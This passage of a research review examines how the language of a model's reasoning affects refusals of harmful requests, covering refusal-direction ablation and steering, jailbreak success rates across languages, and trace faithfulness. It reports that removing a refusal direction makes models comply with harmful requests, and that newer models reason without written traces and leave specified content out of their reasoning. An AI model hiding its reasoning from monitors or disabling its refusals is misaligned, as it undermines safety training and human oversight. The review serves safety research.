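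*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found the same lean towards English in newer models, mainly for nouns and verbs. It also tested steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its text towards a topic. Vectors derived from English text worked better than vectors derived from the language the model was writing in. This is stronger evidence than the lens alone, because steering changes the model's output. Still, English vectors might work better simply because the model represents each topic more clearly in English.

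Gemma-2-27b, the least multilingual model in the study, relied most on English, and the more multilingual Aya-23-35B relied on it least. The mix of languages in their pretraining data is one possible explanation for the difference.

Other experiments suggest that models process different languages through a shared core. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude uses some of the same features (patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts) for English, French and Chinese. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models on different mixes of languages. The models developed shared internal circuits even when the training data had no English or no dominant language. A shared core therefore doesn't depend on English in the training data, although a model's tendency to favour English might.

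Lasbordes and colleagues tested the idea of a shared core by replacing the middle layers of the model that reasoned in Swahili with those of the model that reasoned in English. The combined model still wrote its reasoning in Swahili, and it closed 60% of the gap with English reasoning. If the middle layers worked only with English, the swap should have damaged the Swahili reasoning.

Models most likely use largely the same internal representations across languages, and these are closer to English in models trained mostly on English. A model writing in Swahili may therefore rely on much of the same internal processing as when it writes in English. But the language of the trace can still reflect what happens inside the model. When Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to reasoning models, the mix of scripts in the activations closely matched the mix in the traces, with a consistent bias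 towards Latin letters. This bias is only indirect evidence of a bias towards English, because French, Swahili and many other languages also use Latin letters.

### How much of the reasoning the trace shows

A trace in the user's language is useful for oversight only if it reflects how the model reaches its answer. The experiments on whether the trace determines if a model refuses were in English, but Zhao and colleagues tested models on mathematics in eleven languages. They made each model reason in the language of the question, changed a number in the last sentence of the trace, and let the model answer. The table shows how often the answer repeated the false number, with the average for the ten languages other than English in the last column.

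| Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 24% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 6% |

The two smallest models copied the false number about equally often in English and in other languages. The larger DeepSeek models copied it much less often in English. Qwen3-32B rarely copied it in any language, perhaps because it had seen the problems during training.

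Zhao and colleagues treat copying the false number as a sign of faithfulness because it shows that the answer depends on the trace. By that standard, the larger DeepSeek models' traces were more faithful outside English. But a model that doesn't copy the number may still have used the trace by recalculating the answer from earlier steps. The result is therefore better evidence that these models can recover from an error in English than that their English traces are misleading.

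Poor accuracy makes the low-resource results harder to interpret. Removing the last third of each trace lowered the 32B DeepSeek model's accuracy by 26 points in English and 20 in Swahili. Those losses were 27% of the original accuracy in English and 43% in Swahili, so the model appears to depend on the trace less in Swahili than in English when the loss is measured in points, but more when it is measured as a share of the original accuracy. In Telugu, removing the last third raised accuracy by 22 points, which suggests that the end of the trace had often led the model away from a correct answer.

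Models can also do a growing amount of reasoning that never appears in a trace in any language. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), they reported that many of the properties that let people monitor frontier models were weakening, some faster than expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

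A frontier model may therefore need little or no written reasoning to decide whether to refuse a request. Ri and colleagues could predict most refusals in much smaller models before the reasoning trace began. If the same is true of frontier models, changing the language of the trace may affect their refusals less than it affects the mathematics scores of open models.

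## Does the language of the reasoning change whether a model refuses?

Changing the language of the reasoning usually has only a small effect on how often a model answers harmful requests. Reasoning in English instead of the user's language makes some models safer and others less safe. The effect is much larger in tests where the model makes a judgement, such as whether to launch a nuclear strike in a game, but those tests don't measure refusal.

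A fair test has to keep the request the same and change only the language of the reasoning. Few studies have done this with harmful requests, and the models they used are now fairly old.

### Telling ChatGPT to think in English

In 2023, *All Languages Matter*, the paper that introduced XSafety, tested a very simple remedy for the safety gap. The researchers told ChatGPT to think in English before replying in the user's language. They believed that most of its safety training was in English, and hoped that thinking in English would bring this training to bear on requests in other languages. They used 600 prompts about crime, insults and ethics in each of four languages. These are the shares of unsafe replies:

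| Language | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 13.0% | 2.7% |
| French | 15.4% | 8.1% |
| Chinese | 15.2% | 7.7% |
| Japanese | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| Average | 16.8% | 9.7% |

The average rate fell by 42%, although the small change in Japanese could be due to chance. The new replies also resembled ChatGPT's English refusals, for example by opening with an apology, which fits the researchers' explanation.

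ChatGPT wrote no reasoning trace, so nobody could check whether it reasoned in English, or at all. The researchers compared the instruction to think in English only with no instruction, so asking the model to think first, without naming a language, might have worked as well. The figures cover only unsafe replies, so they don't show whether the model refused harmless requests more often.

The method has little support from newer models. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for small open models that accept images as well as text. One of them, a LLaVA model with 8 billion parameters, had an average attack success rate of 22.3% without the prompt and 25.7% with it. This suggests that the 2023 result doesn't hold for every model, though it isn't a close replication because the harm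 in some requests came mainly from an image.

### The same toxic requests with two reasoning languages

Tam and colleagues could control the reasoning language much better because their models wrote visible traces. They chose 2,000 prompts flagged by OpenAI's moderation filter from a large collection of chatbot conversations, and translated them into seven languages. As in their mathematics experiment, they used opening words to make the models reason either in English or in the language of the prompt. The table shows the average attack success rates.

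| Language of the prompt | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the same language |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 12.3% | 13.3% |
| Russian | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Japanese | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| Chinese | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| Korean | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Swahili | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Telugu | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Russian is the only language with a difference of more than 1 point. The average across the other languages is 6.5% with either kind of reasoning. Chance could easily explain the differences in Chinese, Japanese and Swahili.

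English reasoning had opposite effects in different models, which the averages don't show. For QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, it raised the attack success rate by 1 to 3.5 points in Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Spanish. In Spanish, however, it lowered the average across all four models by 1 point, or 4 points in total. Since the rates for QwQ and Qwen3 each rose by at least 1 point, the rates for the two DeepSeek models must have fallen by a total of about 6 points or more. These two models also lost the most accuracy in mathematics when they reasoned in Spanish, so weaker reasoning may have made their refusals less reliable.

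QwQ and Qwen3 were safer when reasoning in English than in Russian, but they solved almost as many mathematics problems when reasoning in Russian as in English, so poor reasoning doesn't explain the difference in safety. Russian is also one of the few languages these models often reason in by default. Both most often began their reasoning on Russian mathematics problems with a Russian word, so a Russian speaker may get the less safe reasoning without asking for it.

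The opening words of the traces could also have affected the results. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence of a trace can determine whether a model refuses. Tam's English traces began with "Okay", which sounds like agreement, while the usual Japanese and Spanish openings meant "first". This might have made English reasoning look slightly less safe. But the opening words can't explain all the results, because the Russian opening and the Korean opening for QwQ and Qwen3 also meant something like "okay", and English reasoning made these models safer in Russian but less safe in Korean.

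### Why Swahili and Telugu had the lowest rates

Swahili and Telugu have the least training data of the seven languages, yet they had the lowest attack success rates. The models may have failed to understand many of the requests, at least in Swahili, where they did badly on mathematics even when reasoning in English.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found signs of this in two other small models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B refused disguised harmful requests more often in several languages than in English. But when they didn't refuse, their answers were also less harmful outside English, averaging 51 and 55 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 100, compared with 73 for both models in English. The researchers conclude that the models were worse at following the long role-play scenarios in other languages, not that they behaved more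 safely. They also note that many languages need more tokens than English for the same content, so a fixed length limit cuts off more of the answers in these languages and makes them look less harmful.

Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation for Telugu. With English reasoning, QwQ and Qwen3 solved 84% and 87% of the Telugu mathematics problems, so they can read the language reasonably well. But toxic messages may be harder to translate than mathematics, and softening them in translation would also lower the rate. Tam and colleagues don't report how many of the Swahili and Telugu replies were refusals, so their figures don't show whether refusals explain the lower rate.

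Low rates of harmful replies in low-resource languages can also reflect real refusals. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the large Stanford study, hand-checked 300 replies from the model configurations that were least safe in English. They found that the models gave detailed help in English but briefly refused the same requests in low-resource languages. These models were all commercial systems and probably understood the languages better than Tam's smaller models did.

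### A nuclear launch in a board game

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* reports the largest effect of reasoning language. In its game, two fictional countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource. In each round, they choose a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch nuclear weapons). The first nine rounds are fixed, and the model advises Alpha on the tenth. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so launching guarantees victory with no risk of retaliation. The prompt never mentions civilians or ethics.

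The experiment on reasoning language used a scenario in which Alpha is already winning easily and has no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the prompt in English or Japanese, and an instruction to write all its analysis in English or Japanese. Each of the four combinations had 30 runs. The table shows how often the model launched.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
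|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

The two-by-two design separates the effect of the prompt's language from that of the reasoning language. Switching the reasoning from English to Japanese lowered the launch rate by 56 points when the prompt was in English and by 73 points when it was in Japanese. Switching the prompt from English to Japanese lowered the rate by only 13 points with English reasoning and 30 points with Japanese reasoning.

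The figures fit well with the study's conclusion that the reasoning language drives the effect, but the study goes too far in ruling out the prompt language. With Japanese reasoning, switching the prompt to Japanese reduced launches from 11 in 30 to 2 in 30, which is unlikely to be chance.

It's also unclear how much the reasoning mattered. The required reply format put the chosen pressure level before the explanation, so the model would normally have made its choice before writing the analysis that the study examined. Claude may have reasoned privately first, but the study couldn't observe which language it used. The instruction to write in Japanese may have influenced the decision directly, without any reasoning in Japanese.

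### Why the game is not a test of refusal

Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons. The study presented the decision as a move in an academic game so that all the models would take part. Its results therefore show what models choose when they mostly don't refuse. Claude could show restraint by choosing level 8 and still do what the user asked. A model asked for bomb-making instructions has no similar way to comply safely, and developers train it specifically to refuse such requests.

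Japanese is also an unusual test case because Claude handles it well, unlike many low-resource languages, and Japan's history connects the language to nuclear weapons. The study suggests that Japanese text about these weapons contains more about their victims, and that a model reasoning in Japanese draws on those associations. In the same scenario without the added instruction, Claude Sonnet used moral terms or referred to human suffering or excessive force in 80% of its Japanese explanations, compared with 43% of its English ones. Among the English runs, it launched in 1 of the 13 with such language and 11 of the 17 without it. But if the model explained its choice after making it, the moral language may have resulted from the decision rather than caused it.

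Results in other languages complicate the explanation. These are the launch rates in the same scenario, again without the instruction about reasoning:

| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

French stopped Claude from launching a nuclear strike as completely as Japanese did, although France has nuclear weapons and has never suffered a nuclear attack. In Gemini Pro 3.1, French had the opposite effect. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language. A language's associations may affect whether an already hesitant model launches, but they don't seem to restrain a model that prioritizes winning.

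### Moral judgements in English and Chinese

A larger experiment with the same two-by-two design found much smaller effects. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave nine reasoning models personal dilemmas in English and Chinese, told them to reason in one language or the other, and asked them whether the narrator had acted wrongly. Of the dilemmas, 847 came from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 were adapted from a Chinese collection.

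On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of "wrong" verdicts by 7.2 points on average, while changing the story's language shifted it by 3.5 points. The shifts for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same, at 6.9 and 3.3 points. Models were generally more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese than when both were in English.

These figures are the overall share of "wrong" verdicts, which can stay the same even when many individual verdicts change. In most of the models, changing the story's language reversed about as many verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas as changing the reasoning language did. The reversals caused by the reasoning language must have gone more consistently in one direction, so fewer of them cancelled out.

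Li and colleagues also found that the models kept roughly the same moral priorities in both languages but differed in how strictly they applied them. If refusal works in a similar way, a model could recognise the same harm in two languages but have a higher threshold for refusing in one of them. That is only an analogy, because judging a stranger's behaviour is different from deciding whether to help with a crime.

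Other causes are possible. The Chinese traces were about a quarter as long as the English ones, and shorter explanations tended to come with more lenient verdicts. The instruction also told the model that it was a native speaker of the language, so the model may have adopted a persona as well as a language. When the story was in Chinese, some models did not follow the instruction to reason in English. Among the models that mostly followed it, reasoning language still had the larger effect, but the ratio on the Chinese dilemmas fell from about 2.1 to 1.6.

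Claude Sonnet 4 was among the least affected models, with an average shift of less than 3 points for either language change. Its successor's launch rate in the nuclear game shifted by at least 56 points when the reasoning language changed. The two results involve different model versions and languages, but the contrast suggests the effect depends heavily on the topic.

### English safety training or a language's own associations?

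One explanation for these results is that reasoning in English gives a model better access to its English safety training. This would explain why the 2023 instruction helped ChatGPT, and why Tam's models were safer on Russian prompts when they reasoned in English. But English reasoning should then help most in languages with the least safety training of their own, and it made almost no difference in Swahili, though the Swahili rates were so low that there was little room for improvement. *ACTR* also casts doubt on this explanation, since giving two newer models the reasoning they had produced for the English version of a request barely changed their attack success rates in six other languages.

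Answering in English doesn't reliably help either. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), an instruction to answer Punjabi requests in English raised the average attack success rate from 68.9% to 82.2%. The instruction changed the language of the answer, but not necessarily that of the reasoning. Still, English safety training should influence an English answer at least as much. The models may have answered more competently in English, including when the request was harmful.

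The other explanation is that each language carries its own associations about a topic. This fits the nuclear game better, and an experiment on political content also supports it. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) compared Chinese and English prompts in nine models. All nine, including those developed outside China, presented topics in line with the Chinese state's position more often when prompted in Chinese, by 3 to 26 points. Refusal didn't follow the same pattern, and several models refused more often in English. Associations may therefore affect what a model says about a topic more than whether it refuses.

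This second explanation is also hard to prove wrong. If reasoning in Japanese makes a model more cautious, a researcher can point to Japan's history, and if reasoning in French makes another model less cautious, the researcher can easily find a reason for that too. To test the explanation convincingly, researchers would have to predict whether each language will make a model more or less cautious on each topic before running the experiment.

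Both explanations may be partly right, and their importance may depend on the request. Direct requests for criminal help resemble the examples in safety training, so access to that training could matter more. Strategic and moral dilemmas have less obvious right answers, so associations can influence the response more. This would explain why the effects on toxic prompts in Tam's study were mostly small while the effect in the nuclear game was so large, but nobody has tested both kinds of request on the same models.

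The quality of the reasoning may also matter, though probably less for moral questions than for hard mathematics. In *MET* (2026), forcing a small Qwen3 model to reason in the user's language lowered its score on a moral reasoning test by only 2.2 points on average.

Adding a third reasoning language would help to separate these possibilities. For example, researchers could give a model the same harmful Swahili requests and make it reason in Swahili, English or French. If safety depends on English safety training, reasoning in English should be clearly safer than reasoning in French. If the model only needs a language it reasons well in, the two should be about equally safe. If associations matter most, the safest language should change with the topic.

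## Why can a model recognise harm and still comply in some languages?

In many low-resource languages, a model's internal activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the signal is often too weak to trigger a refusal. Similarly, a reasoning model may identify the danger in its reasoning trace and still help. This failure to act on recognised harm explains much of the safety gap between languages, but in the languages a model knows least, such as Yoruba and Zulu, it may not recognise the harm at all.

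### How researchers find a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in a model's activations that controls refusal. They gave 13 open chat models 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, recorded the activations just after each instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

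They did this at every layer and several token positions, then kept the r that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

They tested it in two ways. They first removed the direction, by subtracting from each token's activations, h, the part that lies along r:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, and h · r̂ measures how far h points along it. The models then refused far fewer harmful requests. When the researchers instead added r at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Together, the tests show that the direction affects refusal and doesn't merely accompany it.

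The method compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, rather than refused prompts with answered ones. This hardly matters in English, because these models refuse nearly every harmful request. In a language where a model often complies, the direction it finds may represent harm more than refusal. Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different categories of refusal, although steering a model with them had similar effects.

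### A direction that works across languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated Arditi's prompts into 13 languages to create the PolyRefuse dataset. They then removed the English refusal direction while models answered 572 harmful requests in each language. Compliance rose sharply in every language. Removing directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, usually raising compliance to around 90% or more. Adding a direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages.

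Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, three models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% to 9.6% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B lowered its compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%.

If languages share a refusal direction, something else must explain why refusals fail. Wang and colleagues blame weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measured it with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. Yet the model complied with 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 82.9% in Yoruba, so it was far less safe in the language with better separation. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same reversal, so weak separation, at least as this score measures it, can't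 be the whole explanation.

### Recognition without refusal

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the same three models. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

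| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Harmless requests refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |

To see whether the models still registered the harm, the researchers calculated one direction, v, from all ten high-resource languages, and gave each prompt a harmfulness score:

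s = h · v

They then measured the AUC, which is how often a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above 0.5 even in the language where it was lowest.

A model can score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones in some language and still refuse none of them. Suppose the model refuses any prompt that scores above 6, and that in English harmful prompts score about 10 and harmless ones about 2. If harmful Swahili prompts score 5 and harmless ones −1, the score still separates them perfectly, but the model refuses neither. Aziz and colleagues found this kind of downward shift in all three models. Adding v to the activations restored many refusals, but they had to add more of it for lower-resource languages.

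The study counts refusals, so it doesn't show that the other 56% of replies were harmful. Some may have been irrelevant. Native speakers who checked replies to harmful Amharic prompts for *TukaBench* found that most were irrelevant.

The harmless prompts were also easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, because they were everyday instructions on different topics. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) made the test harder in *Minionese* by rewriting each harmful prompt as a harmless one with the same structure and a similar length. They trained classifiers on the activations of three models in 18 languages. The AUC was at least 0.85 in high- and medium-resource languages and in Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, but was close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

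The evidence that models recognise harm without refusing is therefore stronger in Swahili than in Yoruba. Aziz's study also supports this. In Yoruba, Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

### Strengthening the signal

If the signal is present but too weak, strengthening it should restore refusals. Doing this for every prompt would also make the model refuse harmless requests, so Aziz and colleagues added a small classifier that classifies each prompt once from its activations. If it labels the prompt harmful, the method adds v. Otherwise, the method removes v. They train the classifier mostly on data from high-resource languages and adjust it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The model's weights stay the same.

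The table gives averages across the three models and six low-resource languages. CAST and AdaSteer are earlier steering methods that the researchers adapted to use the same data.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Gate | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

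Only the gate made the models more selective. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed, which suggests that steering did little damage elsewhere.

The target-language examples mattered most for Llama. Without them, the difference between the two refusal rates rose from 15 to 39 points in Qwen and from 60 to 76 in Gemma. In Llama, the difference fell from 27 to 19 points without the examples but rose to 42 with them.

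The models still failed to refuse a third of harmful requests, for reasons that varied by model. In Gemma, 94% of these failures occurred because the classifier labelled the prompt harmless. In Qwen, 68% occurred even though the classifier had labelled the prompt harmful and the method had added v. This problem was worst in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of the harmful prompts but Qwen refused only 32%. A weak harm signal can't explain why Qwen complied with flagged prompts, because adding v had already strengthened that signal. Qwen may not have learned to turn the signal into a refusal in Amharic.

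### How much of the English signal remains?

A study of four African languages seems to contradict these findings. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, created LoDNA, a dataset of harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected literal translations of English prompts and also wrote versions adapted to local culture. The researchers calculated the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each language and measured how much of the English difference it contained:

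retained signal = (r_English · r_other) ÷ (r_English · r_English)

A value of 100% means that the other language's difference reaches as far along the English direction as the English difference does. A negative value means that harmless prompts lie further along it than harmful ones, on average. These are the results for literal translations at layer 16:

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
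|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar results, so cultural wording was not the main cause.

Most of the loss comes from the angle between the English direction and the directions in these languages. The differences in these languages were roughly 30% to 60% as long as the English ones, so they would have retained that share of the signal if they had been parallel to English. These lengths are calculated by dividing each retained share by the cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

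A small positive share can occur with a high AUC, because a small average difference can separate two groups if the prompts within each group vary little. A negative share is harder to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' results. Both studies tested Llama and Qwen2.5 models of similar size in Swahili and Amharic. Oppong and colleagues found negative values in three of the four model-language pairs, while Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts tended to score higher in all four.

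The two groups used different directions, however. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose the layer where removing the direction reduced refusals most (layer 10 for Llama and layer 15 for Qwen). Oppong and colleagues used only English, at layer 16, and never tested whether changing the direction affected refusals. They describe their evidence as correlational and warn that the models split Amharic words into many small pieces, which may distort the measurements. These limitations make their evidence weaker than Aziz's, but only a test with the same prompts and layers would settle the disagreement.

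### Three more low-resource languages

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated Wang's experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests after Ivanova removed each language's refusal direction.

| Language of the request | Nothing removed | English direction removed | Belarusian removed | Bashkir removed | Tajik removed |
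|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | 93.2% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 43.9% | 71.9% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 89.5% | 72.2% | 88.6% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 84.6% | 92.0% |

High compliance in Bashkir and Tajik says little about a direction's effect, because the model complied with most of those requests anyway. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room for compliance each removal used up:

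effect = (compliance after − compliance before) ÷ (1 − compliance before)

Removing the English direction had an effect of 0.89 on Tajik requests, whereas removing the Tajik direction had none. Ivanova concludes that directions transfer well only from languages in which the model already refuses fairly often, and that those from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably work anywhere. The second claim is a little too strong, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, an effect of 0.63.

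Adding the English direction lowered compliance to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse many of these requests when researchers supply the signal, as Aziz and colleagues also found. It still complies with many others, much as Qwen did with the Amharic requests.

How closely the directions match across languages also depends on the layer. The English direction came from layer 30, but Bashkir's direction matched it best at about layers 35 to 40 and Tajik's at about 20 to 25. Using one fixed layer for every language could miss part of the signal, which might explain some of the very low figures for LoDNA.

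These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang and Ivanova show that changing the English direction by hand can control refusals in another language. That can be true even if harmful prompts in that language barely activate the direction on their own, which is what Oppong and colleagues measured. The disagreement is about whether harmful prompts in languages such as Amharic activate it at all.

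### From recognising harm to writing a refusal

The models discussed so far answer without reasoning first. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studies Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and Indian languages. The study calculates a harm direction by comparing harmful with harmless prompts, and a separate refusal direction by comparing refusals with compliant replies. Calculating the two separately avoids the ambiguity in the original method.

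In a middle layer, the harm direction was nearly the same in English and five Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90, although the English vector was at least 1.5 times as long. The refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the harm direction and became strong only in the last layers. The model therefore seems to recognise harm and produce a refusal through largely separate processes, so it can recognise a harmful request and still fail to refuse it.

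When the researchers added the harm direction once, its effect on the probability of refusal faded within a few layers. When they added it at every token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time. Refusal therefore seems to build up as the model writes, so it can fail at more points than a single decision could.

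Kompella and Mahajan also suggest where in Sarvam-30B languages diverge. The model sends each token through a few of its 128 specialised parts, called experts. The experts most closely linked to harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages in the middle of the model, but no more than chance would predict in the last layer. This may be why the model can recognise the same harm in two languages but refuse in only one. The low overlap could also mean that no expert in the last layer tracks harm well, in which case a list of the top ten would be mostly noise. The researchers didn't repeat their refusal-writing experiments on a second reasoning model.

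### Giving a model its English reasoning

*ACTR* describes a more direct test of whether reasoning models use what they recognise. The researchers gave MultiJail prompts to Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B in English and six other languages. They then replaced each non-English trace with the one the model had written for the English version of the same request, and let the model answer in the original language. These are the attack success rates:

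| Language | Qwen3-8B, own trace | Qwen3-8B, English version's trace | Gemma4-12B, own trace | Gemma4-12B, English version's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 9.21% | 10.48% | 6.67% | 6.03% |
| Korean | 14.92% | 15.24% | 8.25% | 8.57% |
| Thai | 13.33% | 11.43% | 6.98% | 6.98% |
| Afrikaans | 15.56% | 14.92% | 9.84% | 8.89% |
| Nepali | 27.62% | 27.94% | 7.62% | 6.67% |
| Bengali | 15.87% | 16.19% | 11.11% | 10.79% |
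| Average | 16.09% | 16.03% | 8.41% | 7.99% |

The swap changed Qwen3's total in Korean, Nepali and Bengali by one harmful answer each (0.32 points, with 315 prompts). If the trace alone decided the outcome, every rate would have moved to about 11.75%, Qwen3's rate in English. The Chinese and Thai rates moved towards it, by four and six answers respectively, but the Nepali rate stayed at 28%.

Differences between the traces therefore don't explain the gap, but the trace itself may still matter. Both models often reason in English whatever the language of the request, so many of the original traces may have been very similar to their replacements.

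### Safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer

The researchers next counted how often a safe trace led to an unsafe answer. For Qwen3-8B, this happened with 0.32% of prompts in English and 6.67% in Nepali. (The paper also gives the English figure as 0.24%, but that would be less than one of the 315 prompts.)

These mismatches are a minority of the harmful answers. In Nepali, they account for only about a quarter of the 27.62% attack success rate. But the gap between languages depends on how much more common they are than in English. The last column below subtracts the mismatches from Qwen3's attack success rate:

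| Language | Attack success rate | Safe trace, unsafe answer | Other harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.75% | 0.32% | 11.43% |
| Chinese | 9.21% | 2.54% | 6.67% |
| Thai | 13.33% | 2.86% | 10.47% |
| Korean | 14.92% | 3.81% | 11.11% |
| Afrikaans | 15.56% | 4.76% | 10.80% |
| Bengali | 15.87% | 5.71% | 10.16% |
| Nepali | 27.62% | 6.67% | 20.95% |

Qwen3 recognises harm and still complies often enough to account for roughly the whole safety gap between English and Thai, Korean, Afrikaans or Bengali. In Nepali, these mismatches account for less than half of the gap. Worse reasoning doesn't easily explain the rest, because replacing the reasoning traces didn't help. Subtracting the mismatches from the gap assumes that both measures count the same answers as harmful, which may not be exactly true.

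The explanation fits Gemma4 even better. About half to two-thirds of its harmful answers in languages other than English followed a safe reasoning trace, compared with 40% in English.

Models can recognise harm and still comply even in English, as Yong and Bach's models did after training on mathematics. *ACTR* adds that, in these two models, this happens more often outside English.

### Do answers draw less on the trace?

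To explain the mismatches, the researchers measured how much the trace contributes to the answer. Before writing each token, a model uses attention to gather information from the text so far. Its attention layers give every earlier token a weight and add up the weighted information into one vector, o_all. The part that comes from the trace is o_trace. The researchers calculated

R = average of ‖o_trace‖² ÷ ‖o_all‖²

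over the answer's tokens and the later half of the model's layers, where ‖o‖ is the length of a vector. Their think gap score is R in English minus R in the other language. A positive score means that the trace contributes less to the answer in that language.

For each model, the score was highest in the language with the highest attack success rate, which was Nepali for Qwen3 and Bengali for Gemma4. Across the other languages, the score and the attack success rate were only loosely correlated.

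R also measures how much the trace contributes, regardless of its content, and drawing less on a trace that plans a harmful answer could make a model safer. The paper's proof that a positive score means a weaker push towards safety assumes that whatever the trace contributes favours a safe answer. R might also be lower outside English, even on harmless questions, simply because a model that has reasoned in English can reuse words from its trace in an English answer but not in a Nepali one.

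The researchers then looked for the parts of the model that carry safety information from the trace to the answer. They ran 700 harmful queries in each of the six languages, with thinking on and off, and disabled small units in the attention layers to see how much the answer's internal representation changed. They selected units that were in the top 3% with thinking on but not with thinking off, and called them "safety think neurons". Disabling all the selected units raised the attack success rate on MultiJail, averaged over the seven languages, much more than disabling the same number of random units in the same layers:

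| Model | Nothing disabled | Random units disabled | Selected units disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.46% | 15.87% | 31.07% |
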